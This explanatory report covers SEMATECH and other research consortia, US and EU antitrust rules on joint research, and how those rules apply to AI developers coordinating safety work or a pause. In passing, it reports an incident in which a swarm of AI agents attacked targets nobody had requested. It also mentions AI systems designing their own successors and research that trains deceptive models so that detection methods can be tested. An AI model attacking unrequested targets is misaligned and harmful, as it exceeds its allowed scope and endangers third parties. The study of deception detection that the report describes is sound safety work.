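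By 2004 the partners' revenue from new products was only 9 percent of the original budgets. They would have needed about 13 times that amount in additional revenue just to recover what they and the government had spent, even if the products had cost nothing to make. Adams and Link found no sign of spillovers between the ventures that could have offset the loss. The low revenue is not very surprising, though, because the programme was meant for research that companies expected to bring them little profit.

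Adams and Link blame rivalry between the partners. Partners did research together but developed and sold products separately to avoid splitting the revenue. Nearly a third reported that they could not protect new discoveries from the venture, and this group obtained fewer patents. A firm's revenue tended to be lower when other partners put extra money into development, as one would expect if they were competing for the same customers. Ventures in which a firm's most important partner was its customer earned more.

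This supports SEMATECH's turn towards vertical cooperation, but it is less direct evidence against cooperating with rivals. Having a competitor as the most important partner made no significant difference to revenue. Few firms named a competitor as their main partner, so the survey could easily have missed an effect. The survey also had no comparison group of companies doing similar research alone, and those companies might have lost just as much money.

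### The roadmap and faster chip generations

Chip prices fell faster after the industry moved to two-year generations in the mid-1990s. Flamm calculates that microprocessor prices, adjusted for quality, fell by about 40 percent a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 62 percent a year from 1995 to 1999. Prices for the most common type of memory chip fell by 8 percent a year in the first period and 53 percent in the second.

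The faster pace caused only part of this. Flamm attributes about half of the fall in microprocessor prices in the late 1990s to cheaper manufacturing, and the rest mainly to better designs. He attributes between one-sixth and one-third of the manufacturing half to the change from three years to two, so the change accounts for roughly 8 to 17 percent of the total fall. He thinks this estimate is somewhat too low, because smaller circuits also run faster, and he counts that gain under design.

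The roadmap can account for only some of that 8 to 17 percent. SEMATECH had adopted the goal of faster generations in its plan of the early 1990s, and Flamm believes that joint planning helped the industry reach it. But the 1994 roadmap still scheduled new generations about three years apart, and the next generation arrived a year early. The two-year schedule entered the roadmap only in 1997, after companies had already sped up. Growing global competition also gave every chip maker a reason to hurry. All the leading companies used the roadmap, so there are no outsiders to compare them with.

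Still, a common schedule could have helped chip makers and their suppliers be ready for a new generation of chips at the same time, without making anyone more inventive. A similar schedule for AI chips, power and data centres might bring more capable models sooner, which would be a drawback for anyone who wants more time for safety work.

### Other reasons for the American recovery

American chip makers regained much of their lost market share after SEMATECH began, and its supporters often gave it some of the credit. One member told Irwin and Klenow that it was "a key ingredient" in the revival. But the industry's profits began to recover in 1988, before SEMATECH finished its first chips in March 1989.

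Several other changes came at about the right time to help American chipmakers. The dollar had lost much of its value, which made American chips cheaper abroad and Japanese chips more expensive in the United States. A trade agreement with Japan had weakened foreign competition. As microprocessors became more important than memory chips, demand moved towards products in which American firms were strong.

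Japan's economy stagnated after share and property prices collapsed in the early 1990s, and South Korean companies, led by Samsung, took over much of the memory-chip business. Either change could have reduced Japan's share of the market even if American factories had not improved. SEMATECH may have contributed to the American recovery, particularly by strengthening equipment makers, but no study has separated its effect from those of other causes. Irwin and Klenow thought that the dollar, the trade agreement and the move to microprocessors might explain most of the recovery.

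### Do research partners collude?

Rivals who meet to plan research could also use the meetings to agree on prices or output. Firms keep such agreements secret, so economists have to look for indirect signs.

*Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2014) uses market shares to test whether research ventures help their members collude. Useful research should cut the members' costs or improve their products, and so win customers from outsiders. Firms that collude sell less to keep prices high, and outsiders pick up some of their customers. A drop in the partners' market share may therefore be a sign of collusion. The paper applies this test to ventures registered under the 1984 American law on cooperative research, correcting for the fact that firms choose whether to join and how much to spend. It finds signs of collusion in large networks of direct competitors that belonged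 to several ventures at once.

Partners might also lose market share because their research failed, so the test depends on the corrections working well. If the finding is right, the main danger comes from the same rivals meeting repeatedly, more than from any single venture. AI developers could easily end up in that position because there are so few at the frontier. If they set up four or five joint bodies, much the same companies would probably sit on all of them.

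Sovinsky's *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (2022) used a change in antitrust enforcement instead. In 1993 the US Justice Department made it easier for a company to escape punishment by being the first to confess to a cartel. Price fixing became riskier because partners had more reason to report each other, but joint research was as useful as before. IPdigIT's *Is R&D cooperation a steppingstone to collusion?* (2013) explains that firms that wanted only to do research should therefore have been just as willing to join ventures after the change.

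Using data on ventures formed between 1986 and 2001, Sovinsky estimates that the change reduced the probability of joining a research venture by 41 percent among computer and semiconductor makers, 34 percent among telecommunications firms and 33 percent among oil refiners. In an earlier version of the paper, Sovinsky and Helland estimated an average drop of 30 percent.

Congress also widened the research law in 1993 to cover joint production, but that should have made ventures more attractive, so it can't explain the drop. A more serious difficulty is that honest firms may also have stayed away, for fear that a partner would report an innocent conversation as price fixing. Some of the lost ventures may therefore have been useful.

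The two studies reach similar conclusions by quite different methods, which makes both more believable. But neither observed firms fixing prices, and neither shows that SEMATECH's members colluded. Chip prices fell rapidly in the late 1990s, which would be odd if the members had colluded, although prices might have fallen even faster without collusion.

The evidence on collusion is a poor guide to whether AI developers could keep a promise to delay a model. Firms that limit sales can start earning higher prices at once, while a firm that delays a new technology may lose its place to a rival that keeps going. These studies do offer some encouragement to people who want developers to slow down, since they suggest that rivals who often work together may find it easier to hold back. But the chip makers' failure to return to three-year generations is evidence against this.

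### How strong the evidence is

| Finding | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Many members thought SEMATECH worth its cost | Strong | They kept paying after the subsidy ended |
| Consortia produce more patents when their members use similar technology | Strong for Japan, untested for AI | Branstetter and Sakakibara, in several tests |
| Basic research suits consortia better than applied research | Moderate | The same study, but for a smaller group of consortia |
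| Ventures among frequent partners who are rivals can aid collusion | Moderate | Two indirect tests with similar results |
| SEMATECH lowered its members' research spending | Weak | Estimates vary with the method and the firms compared |
| SEMATECH helped firms that did not join | Weak | Horrigan's share prices |
| Competition between partners makes joint research less productive | Weak | Japanese patents and Adams and Link's survey, neither conclusive |
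| The roadmap caused the faster chip generations | Weak | The timing partly fits, but there is no comparison group |
| SEMATECH caused the American recovery | Unknown | Too many other changes happened at once |
| SEMATECH repaid the public's money | Unknown | No study measured the return to society |
| Joint research makes a dangerous technology safer | Unknown | None of these studies measured safety |

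## Antitrust limits on joint research

Gordon Moore blamed antitrust law for some of the early silence among chip makers. They worried about section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, it would ban almost any contract, because two firms that agree on anything give up some freedom to trade, so the courts read it as banning only unreasonable restraints.

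The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce the act, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. States can also sue, as can businesses and individuals, who bring most antitrust cases, as Felstead notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). A private plaintiff who wins normally collects three times the loss. A research venture may therefore face expensive suits from customers or competitors even if the government has no objection to it.

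### Per se illegality and the rule of reason

Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, meaning that they won't consider any justification for them. The FTC and Department of Justice's *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000) gives a less obvious example. Two of the only three makers of carburetors, a part that mixes fuel and air in older car engines, agree that one will design carburetors for the car models of even-numbered years and the other for those of odd-numbered years. Both save on design and new tools, but carmakers can choose between only two suppliers each year instead of three. The agencies thought this agreement was probably illegal per se.

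Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. In another of the agencies' examples, two software companies each have slightly more than 10 percent of the word processor market, which two larger firms dominate. The smaller companies are good at different parts of the design and could write a much better program together than either could alone. Developing it jointly may make them stronger competitors.

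Both pairs of firms avoid some design work, but the software companies combine their skills to make something new, while the carburetor makers only promise not to compete with each other. The agencies called the software companies' kind of arrangement "integration" and warned that firms could not get the same treatment by calling a bare promise a joint venture.

An agreement can still fail under the rule of reason. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that college sports teams have to agree on some things, because they couldn't hold games without common rules. It therefore applied the rule of reason to the NCAA's limits on televised football, but still struck them down.

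Joint research normally falls under the rule of reason as well, and the agencies considered most of it good for competition. They worried mainly that partners would slow their research. This is more likely when the partners already earn high profits from a product that the research would replace, or when few other firms have what they need to do the same research. But firms do much of their research in secret, so partners who agree to go slowly may find it hard to check on one another.

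### Two cases against carmakers

In 1955 the main American carmakers agreed to share patents on pollution-control equipment without charging one another royalties. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The department alleged that since 1953 they had conspired not to compete in developing, making or installing this equipment.

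According to the complaint, the companies had agreed to limit publicity about their research, to appraise outsiders' patents jointly, and to install new devices only on a date they all accepted. In 1961 they allegedly held back a device that returned leaking engine gases to the engine to be burned. Cars sold outside California did not get it until the 1963 models, although the companies could have fitted it a year earlier. They then allegedly delayed an improved version. In 1964, the government alleged, they agreed to tell California officials that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After California approved devices made by other companies, the carmakers fitted exhaust controls to their 1966 models.

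The economic models assume that research makes a product cheaper to produce, but a pollution device made a car more expensive and gave the buyer almost nothing. A carmaker that developed one first could not charge much extra for it, and the patent agreement gave its rivals the same invention for free. A working device would also have shown regulators that the technology was practical, and they might then have required it on every car. Each company was better off if nobody went first, and regular contact helped them trust each other to hold back.

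The companies settled in September 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls, exchanging confidential technical information about those controls, and jointly appraising outsiders' patents. With limited exceptions, it also barred them from making joint statements to regulators about emission standards. They had to license the patents from the old agreement royalty-free to anyone. Since there was no trial, no court decided whether the government's account was true.

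Joint research in the industry continued after the settlement. In 1992 General Motors, Ford and Chrysler set up the United States Council for Automotive Research, whose joint projects included work on emissions.

In a similar case, the European Commission did formally find in July 2021 that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had illegally limited competition over the cleaning of diesel exhaust. Their cars injected a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to break down harmful nitrogen oxides. Between 2009 and 2014 the companies' engineers met regularly and agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks, how far a car should be able to travel between refills, and an estimate of a car's average AdBlue consumption.

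All the companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required. By agreeing on these figures, the companies assured each other that none would try to win customers by doing so. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines because this was its first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development, with no price fixing or division of markets.

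The Commission also told the companies that they could standardise the AdBlue tank's filler opening, discuss quality standards for the liquid and jointly develop dosing software. These tasks helped the system work without determining how well any company's cars would clean their exhaust.

The carmakers in both cases broke the law, or allegedly did so, by coordinating how far or how fast each company would go, which delayed or limited equipment that protected the public. They could have shared a good deal of research without this coordination. A promise among rivals to delay a dangerous product would be meant to protect the public, but it would take the same legal form as the carmakers' agreements.

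### What firms get by registering

Supporters of the 1984 research law argued that the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology, according to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026). The law covered research and prototyping. In 1993 Congress extended it to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA). The 1984 version would not have covered U.S. Memories, the failed plan to make memory chips jointly.

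A venture registers by notifying the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* requires the filing to name the venture's members and describe its nature and objectives. A production venture must also disclose the nationality of its members and of whoever controls them. The government publishes a short notice in the Federal Register within 30 days and keeps the rest of the filing confidential. To keep its full protection, the venture must report any change of membership within 90 days.

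The paperwork is light but can continue for decades. NCMS, a consortium for manufacturing research, filed its first notification on 20 February 1987, and the notice appeared on 17 March. NCMS was still reporting new and departing members more than twenty years later (Department of Justice, 2009).

The Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA* explains that a venture gets some protection even without registering. Courts must judge its joint research under the rule of reason in cases under both state and federal law. They must consider competition in research as well as in products, and they can take worldwide capacity into account. Counting worldwide capacity would have helped SEMATECH, whose members dominated American chip making but faced large Japanese competitors. A venture that wins in court can also recover its legal costs if the plaintiff's case was frivolous or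 in bad faith.

Registration also limits damages. If a court found that a venture broke the law and cost its customers $100 million, the members would normally owe $300 million. If they had registered, they would owe $100 million plus interest. Either way, they would also pay the customers' legal costs.

The government doesn't approve a venture by publishing its notice. Either agency can still sue, and a court can still order the venture to stop. The limit on damages applies only to activities within the scope of the filing, and only to claims that plaintiffs bring after the protection takes effect. The law also excludes several kinds of conduct altogether:

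| Conduct | Treatment under the NCRPA |
|---|---|
| Joint experiments; building and testing prototypes | Covered |
| Licensing the venture's results | Covered |
| Making a product jointly | Covered, but damages are limited only if the main facilities are in the US and any foreign members come from countries that treat American firms equally |
| Exchanging prices, costs or sales figures | Excluded unless the venture reasonably needs them |
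| Dividing up a market | Excluded |
| Restricting what members produce outside the venture | Excluded |
| Restricting members' other research | Excluded unless reasonably necessary to protect confidential information or the venture's results |

Excluded conduct is not automatically illegal, but ordinary antitrust law applies to it, with triple damages and possibly the per se rule. The American carmakers' alleged delays would be excluded because they restricted what each company fitted to its own cars. Two firms that pool a research project face much more legal risk if they also promise not to run projects of their own.

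Since 2004 the law has also protected organisations that write voluntary technical standards, as long as they follow open and balanced procedures. It does not protect the participating companies in the same way. If an industry body adopts a common test, the body may owe only single damages, while the rivals on its committee remain liable for triple damages.

### What SEMATECH shows about the 1984 law

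SEMATECH registered under the law in 1988. Its plan was the kind Congress had in mind, since its members did research and built test chips together but sold nothing jointly. Registration meant that a company suing SEMATECH would have had to show that the joint work harmed competition, not just that fourteen competitors had agreed to it, and could have collected only its actual losses.

Moore recalled that the law let chip makers talk more freely, which is evidence that it mattered to them. But SEMATECH might still have formed without the law. The companies founded it three years after the law passed, and by then Japanese competition and the government's interest had given them other reasons to act.

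MCC is a better test, because its founders went ahead in 1982, before Congress had passed any such law. The Justice Department reviewed their plans and did not stop them. Even then, courts would probably have judged most joint research under the rule of reason, and the department had said so in its 1980 guide to research ventures. The new law therefore changed the legal rule less than it changed the cost of losing a case and perhaps the advice of cautious company lawyers.

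Registrations are also a poor measure of the law's effect. Hundreds of ventures have filed, but even companies that would have cooperated anyway have a strong reason to file, because a short letter cuts their possible damages by two-thirds. SEMATECH never had to defend its research in an antitrust trial, so its history does not show how a court would have applied the law to it.

### Why safety may fail as a defence

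In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the defence that an agreement among rivals protected the public. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do cheap and careless work, and that badly designed structures endanger lives.

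The court did not examine whether this was true. It held that the rule of reason considers only an agreement's effects on competition, and that the society was arguing that competition itself was harmful. Congress had decided in favour of competition, so only Congress could make exceptions. The court noted that cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also hurt people, and said judges could not protect the public by giving the manufacturers monopoly powers.

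This can seem perverse when the danger is real, but companies often have commercial reasons for the restrictions they defend as safety measures, and courts are badly placed to tell commercial motives from safety concerns. The engineers' ban covered simple jobs as well as difficult ones, which safety did not require. An anonymous expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warns that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

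Safety can still help justify joint research if it makes competition work better. Joint research that leads to a safer machine gives buyers a better product, and a common test can help them compare products. This defence fails when the safety benefit comes from competing less. Harm to people who neither make nor buy the product is especially hard to take into account, because the rule of reason, like the economic models of joint research, mainly covers effects on the market.

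Lawyers disagree about how much cooperation this allows. Another of the Chamber's experts says the engineers' case arguably bars agencies from weighing safety against lost competition, and that agencies lack the expertise to do it. Others on the same panel think the ordinary rule of reason can distinguish real safety cooperation from a cover for collusion. The experts may have different agreements in mind, since an agreement to use a common test is far easier to defend than an agreement to delay.

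American enforcers have recently taken a hard line on environmental agreements. Legal 500's *Proceed With Caution* (2026), written by lawyers at Mayer Brown, reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson considers any collaboration among competitors a threat if it raises prices, limits choice or reduces output. In August 2025 the FTC closed an investigation into truck makers that had agreed with California to follow its strict emission rules, after the companies promised not to enforce the deal. In 1969 the government had sued carmakers for agreeing to reduce pollution too slowly. In both cases the government objected to rivals deciding together what each would sell.

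### The 2000 guidelines and their withdrawal

Companies planning a joint project want to know whether the government is likely to sue. The 2000 guidelines gave them a partial answer for 24 years. The FTC said at the time that these were the first guidelines the two agencies had issued jointly on a broad range of agreements between competitors.

The guidelines included two "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration. One covered partners that together held no more than 20 percent of any affected market. The other covered effects on research competition, and applied if at least three independent research efforts outside the collaboration had the means and incentive to do similar work. Neither covered agreements that were illegal per se. SEMATECH's members would have held well over 20 percent of a purely American market, but they might have qualified under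 the research test because several large Japanese firms were doing similar work.

The safety zones described the agencies' own plans and did not stop anyone else from suing. The agencies could also challenge conduct inside a zone in unusual circumstances, so the Department of Justice has distinguished the zones from true safe harbours.

Under the guidelines, sharing current prices and future plans was also riskier than sharing old data, and sharing figures for a single company was riskier than sharing figures that hid each company's identity. SEMATECH's comparison of its members' performance was anonymous, so it would have looked fairly safe in that respect. The agencies suggested keeping marketing staff out of research projects so that engineers could talk without passing commercial plans to the people who set prices.

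The agencies treated a deeper partnership as a merger if the partners combined their operations, ended all competition between themselves in a market and did not commit to separating within about ten years. A joint laboratory that left its members free to compete did not come close to meeting these conditions, but rivals that handed over an entire line of business might have met them.

In December 2024 the FTC voted 3–2 to withdraw the guidelines, and the Justice Department joined it. The FTC said the guidelines were no longer reliable and told companies to consult the statutes and court decisions instead. The withdrawal left the NCRPA and the case law unchanged, but companies lost the safety zones and the agencies' account of how they would apply the law.

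Ferguson had voted against the withdrawal and later became chairman. On 23 February 2026 the two agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance, and Ferguson said the old guidelines had been withdrawn "entirely out of spite and resentment", according to the FTC. The agencies asked which topics, technologies and business arrangements needed attention. They later extended the comment deadline from April to 21 May, according to the Department of Justice's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026).

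Respondents disagreed about safety zones. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, regretted the loss of the zones in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) and argued that they made compliance cheaper for ordinary, useful collaborations. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which favours strong enforcement, wanted the agencies to do without the zones and to drop the suggestion that antitrust enforcement discourages useful cooperation. A fixed limit is easy for a company to follow, but it can also protect a harmful agreement that falls below it.

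In July several experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked for safe harbours to return. In November most of the experts on the Chamber's panel still saw a need for guidance, and no replacement guidelines had appeared by early December 2026. In the meantime a company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed project. A company can also ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Both procedures require the company to describe its plans in detail, and neither prevents private plaintiffs from suing.

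### European rules on joint research

Article 101 of the European Union's founding treaty contains a ban much like section 1. It specifically covers agreements that limit technical development, and the German carmakers broke that part of the ban. But the article allows an agreement that meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place.

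For joint research, the Commission has turned these conditions into more definite rules. Regulation 2023/1066 exempts qualifying agreements automatically, so companies do not have to file anything. According to the regulation, as quoted by Felstead, joint research is expected to do the most good when partners bring "complementary skills, assets or activities". Competitors qualify if their combined share of the relevant markets is no more than 25 percent when they sign. The exemption lasts for the whole research period and, if the partners use the results jointly, for seven years after the resulting product first goes on sale.

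All partners must generally have full access to the final results, both for further research and for commercial use. SEMATECH's practice of sharing results with every member fits this requirement well. MCC showed some results only to the companies that had paid for the relevant programme, which would probably meet the requirement only if each programme counted as a separate agreement.

The exemption does not cover agreements in which partners fix prices or, with some exceptions, limit output. It also does not cover agreements that stop a partner from doing independent research in unrelated fields, or in the same field once the joint work is over. The Commission can withdraw the exemption from an agreement that turns out to harm competition.

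The Commission's 2023 guidelines are also more open to environmental agreements than American practice is. Mayer Brown's lawyers note that many of these agreements fall outside the European ban altogether. Others may qualify under the four conditions, and the Commission will count some wider benefits to society if the product's buyers share in them. Companies can therefore defend an agreement by its public benefits, which is much harder in an American court after *Professional Engineers*. This did not help the German carmakers, whose agreement did not make the air cleaner.

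Research partners with more than 25 percent of a market can still collaborate in Europe, but they have to judge for themselves whether they meet the four conditions. In the United States, a venture can register under the NCRPA whatever its market share.

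## How antitrust law applies to AI developers who cooperate

A frontier AI developer's safety team might want to warn rivals about a trick that makes models give out weapons instructions, while its chief executive wants to propose that every leading company delay its next model by six months. Both hope to protect the public. The company's lawyer could probably approve the warning the same day, but the proposed delay could expose the company to triple damages.

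Felstead's 2025 paper lists ways AI developers could cooperate on safety. They could report incidents and near misses to one another, exchange safety methods, test models jointly, write technical standards, share computing power for safety work, build models together or agree to pause. He warns that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies from cooperating even where the law allows it. In 2024, Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on what safety cooperation it could lawfully join.

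### Cooperation ranked by legal risk

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, calls a coordinated pause the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. The rules on joint research suggest how to rank the other forms by antitrust risk.

| Cooperation | Legal risk | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about threats and incidents | Low | Revealing release dates or commercial plans |
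| Joint testing and common tests | Low | Agreeing not to release models that fail |
| Pooled safety research and computing power | Low to moderate | Limiting each member's own research |
| Models built jointly for safety tests | Low to moderate | Using the project to shut out smaller rivals |
| One frontier model built jointly | Moderate to high | Members giving up their own competing models |
| An agreed pause | Very high | Binding promises, inspections and penalties |

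A warning is usually safe because rivals can act on it without learning much about the sender's business. It becomes riskier if the sender adds that the model in question will go on sale in March, since rivals then know when they will face a new competitor. An intermediary could remove such details.

When developers agree only on how to measure a danger, each company still decides what to do about the result. If they also agree not to release any model that fails, they are deciding together what each may sell. People who care about safety may want that promise, but it raises the developers' antitrust risk, moving them from the low end of the table towards the high end.

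Pooled safety research resembles SEMATECH's work. Courts would judge it under the rule of reason, and the partners could limit the damages they might owe by registering under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA).

Felstead uses "joint model development" to mean companies building models together for safety testing. For example, researchers might train a model to deceive so that they can check which methods catch it. Nobody would sell such a model, so it closely resembles pooled research in legal terms.

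Joint frontier development is riskier because the partners would be building the product they compete to sell. The software companies in the antitrust agencies' 2000 guidelines were small firms challenging larger ones, whereas a joint model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would combine the leaders. If each company also kept developing its own models, customers might gain a better product and lose little choice. If all three stopped, the agencies might well treat the venture as a merger.

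### Why an enforceable pause is easy to prove

The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for coordinated pausing in 2023, which Felstead considers the most developed plan of its kind. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops further work on it.
3. Other developers hear about the failure and stop work on similar models.
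4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and look for ways to make it safe.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

The third step makes the scheme different from a company's own safety policy. A developer that has to stop alone will lose ground to its rivals, so it has a reason not to look hard for dangers. It has less to lose by being honest if the others have to stop too. But a second developer would then hold back its product because a competitor's model had failed a test, and arrangements of this sort draw the most suspicion under antitrust law.

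In the loosest version Alaga and Schuett describe, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This carries little legal risk because the developers make no agreement, but it may achieve little. Anthropic has said that if one company paused alone, it "would change who the front-runner is" without creating a wider process for deciding what to do. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce extreme risks from technology, called on all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused.

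A formal pausing agreement is much riskier. Felstead thinks a court might treat it as a bare promise among competitors to limit output, which would be illegal per se. In a third version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and tells everyone when to pause. He finds this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

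Separate contracts may also give less protection than they appear to. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which listed all eight as recipients and asked each to set minimum ticket prices for cinemas that showed its films later. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court inferred an agreement among them without direct evidence that they had discussed it with one another. AI developers that signed identical contracts with one auditor, each knowing that the others would sign, would be in a similar position.

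To win a case under section 1 of the Sherman Act, a plaintiff first has to prove that the companies agreed. Price fixers make this difficult by meeting secretly and writing little down. But developers who want a pause to last need explicit promises, because nobody will stop for a vague one. They also need to notify one another when a model fails, which creates a record of companies stopping because of a rival, and they need inspections to verify compliance and penalties for violations. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

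Agreements to slow research are normally hard to police because companies keep their research secret. Placing an inspector inside each company would solve that problem for a safety pause, but it would work equally well for a cartel.

### The statements of September 2026

In a mid-2026 essay about AI systems that could design their own successors, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a fuller proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

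Amodei was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also pointed to an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought even an extra year or two of safety work before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He said slowing down did not mean halting training, and acknowledged that some of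 the coordination among companies was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested the government mediate talks between the companies or at least make them possible. He thought officials could stay out of the talks, but that the companies would need "a narrow waiver" for some of their safety conversations. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly responded favourably the same day.

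Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation before starting work. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

Amodei and Altman may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Companies can discuss tests and dangers without much legal risk, so OpenAI probably did not need an exemption for that. But Amodei's plan also included limits on the rate of progress. A waiver that covered only conversations would let companies negotiate such limits but not necessarily implement them.

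### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs are in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, so that customers would get less for their money. They are asking for triple damages, a court order against the agreement and a jury trial.

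Stan reports that the plaintiffs rely entirely on named executives' public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or anonymous witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew they were coordinating and might be breaking the law, and that Altman's reply shows that they meant to go ahead anyway.

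They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to, because after *Professional Engineers* even a sincere concern for safety may not be a defence.

The companies' best reply may be that they never made an agreement. Executives who praise the same proposal may each be giving their own opinion, and none of the statements that Huamani and Stan quote sets a limit on training, a starting date or a penalty. But a court can find an agreement without a signed contract if companies knowingly join a common plan, as happened to the film distributors in 1939. Lehane's statement could matter more than the public praise. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs could demand records of what the companies discussed during those weeks.

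Harm may be harder to prove than agreement. The plaintiffs sued only six days after the essay appeared, so slower progress had little time to harm subscribers. A court can order companies to stop an illegal agreement before it does damage, but it will not award money for losses that have not happened. The judge would also have to decide whether improving a product more slowly counts as limiting output. The companies were still selling their existing models, but the agencies' example of carburetor makers suggests that rivals can break the law by agreeing to take turns at design work.

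A vaguer understanding between the companies would give them a better chance in court, but it would also be less likely to slow anyone down.

No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. Even a win for the plaintiffs would probably not settle whether developers may build a model together, because the lawsuit concerns an alleged agreement to slow down. If the companies win because they never agreed on anything, the ruling will be even less relevant to a joint venture, which would have a written contract.

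### Attempts to get an exemption

Some members of Congress had tried to protect cooperation between AI companies before Amodei wrote his essay. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. The effort involved Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff. The exemption had not become law by the time of the lawsuit, and the plaintiffs stressed that Congress had enacted none.

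The companies later went further. By October they had asked both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Trump administration was using "moat" in the business sense of something that keeps competitors away from a company's customers.

The objection has some force, because leading companies might like a slower race that they are already winning. Amodei himself wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". But whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on its terms. If only the most capable models have to wait, smaller companies can catch up. If everyone has to slow down by the same amount, or pay for tests that only large companies can afford, the leaders keep their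 lead.

Trump had made a different complaint in September, when he asked why the companies wanted regulation that would, if strongly implemented, drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". One objection is to regulation and the other to an exemption, but it is hard to believe that the companies want both their own ruin and a protected market.

Huamani reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a Senate hearing there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition.

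Federal regulators could not give the companies all the protection they want by promising not to sue. Felstead notes that state attorneys general do not have to follow federal enforcement policy, and private customers brought the Buist case. Only a law exempting the companies could stop such a suit, and even that would not protect them from the European Commission.

### Four policies tested on a laboratory and a pause

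People who argue about an antitrust exemption often have different kinds of cooperation in mind, so it helps to test each policy on the same two hypothetical plans. In the first, three leading developers each pay $50 million for a joint laboratory that studies how to detect when an AI model is deceiving its testers. Each company gets all the results, does whatever other research it likes and releases its own models when it chooses. In the second, the same companies agree to pause if an outside tester finds that any of their models can design its own successor without human help. All three would then stop training more capable models until the tester approved new safeguards.

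A statutory exemption would give company lawyers the most certainty about whether cooperation is legal. Felstead argues that a developer's general counsel has to consider the risk of years of litigation, with triple damages and further class actions, even if the company would eventually win. As a result, useful cooperation may never begin, and nobody outside the company will know that it was possible. He wants a narrow mechanism with conditions, not a general release from antitrust law.

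An exemption would do fairly little for the laboratory, which could already register under the NCRPA, but it could turn the pause from a probable violation into lawful conduct. However, Congress would then be letting three companies decide when some of the industry's most important work stops. It would have to specify who could serve as the tester, what would end a pause and how to keep the companies from prolonging one for profit, and a law with all those conditions would start to look like regulation.

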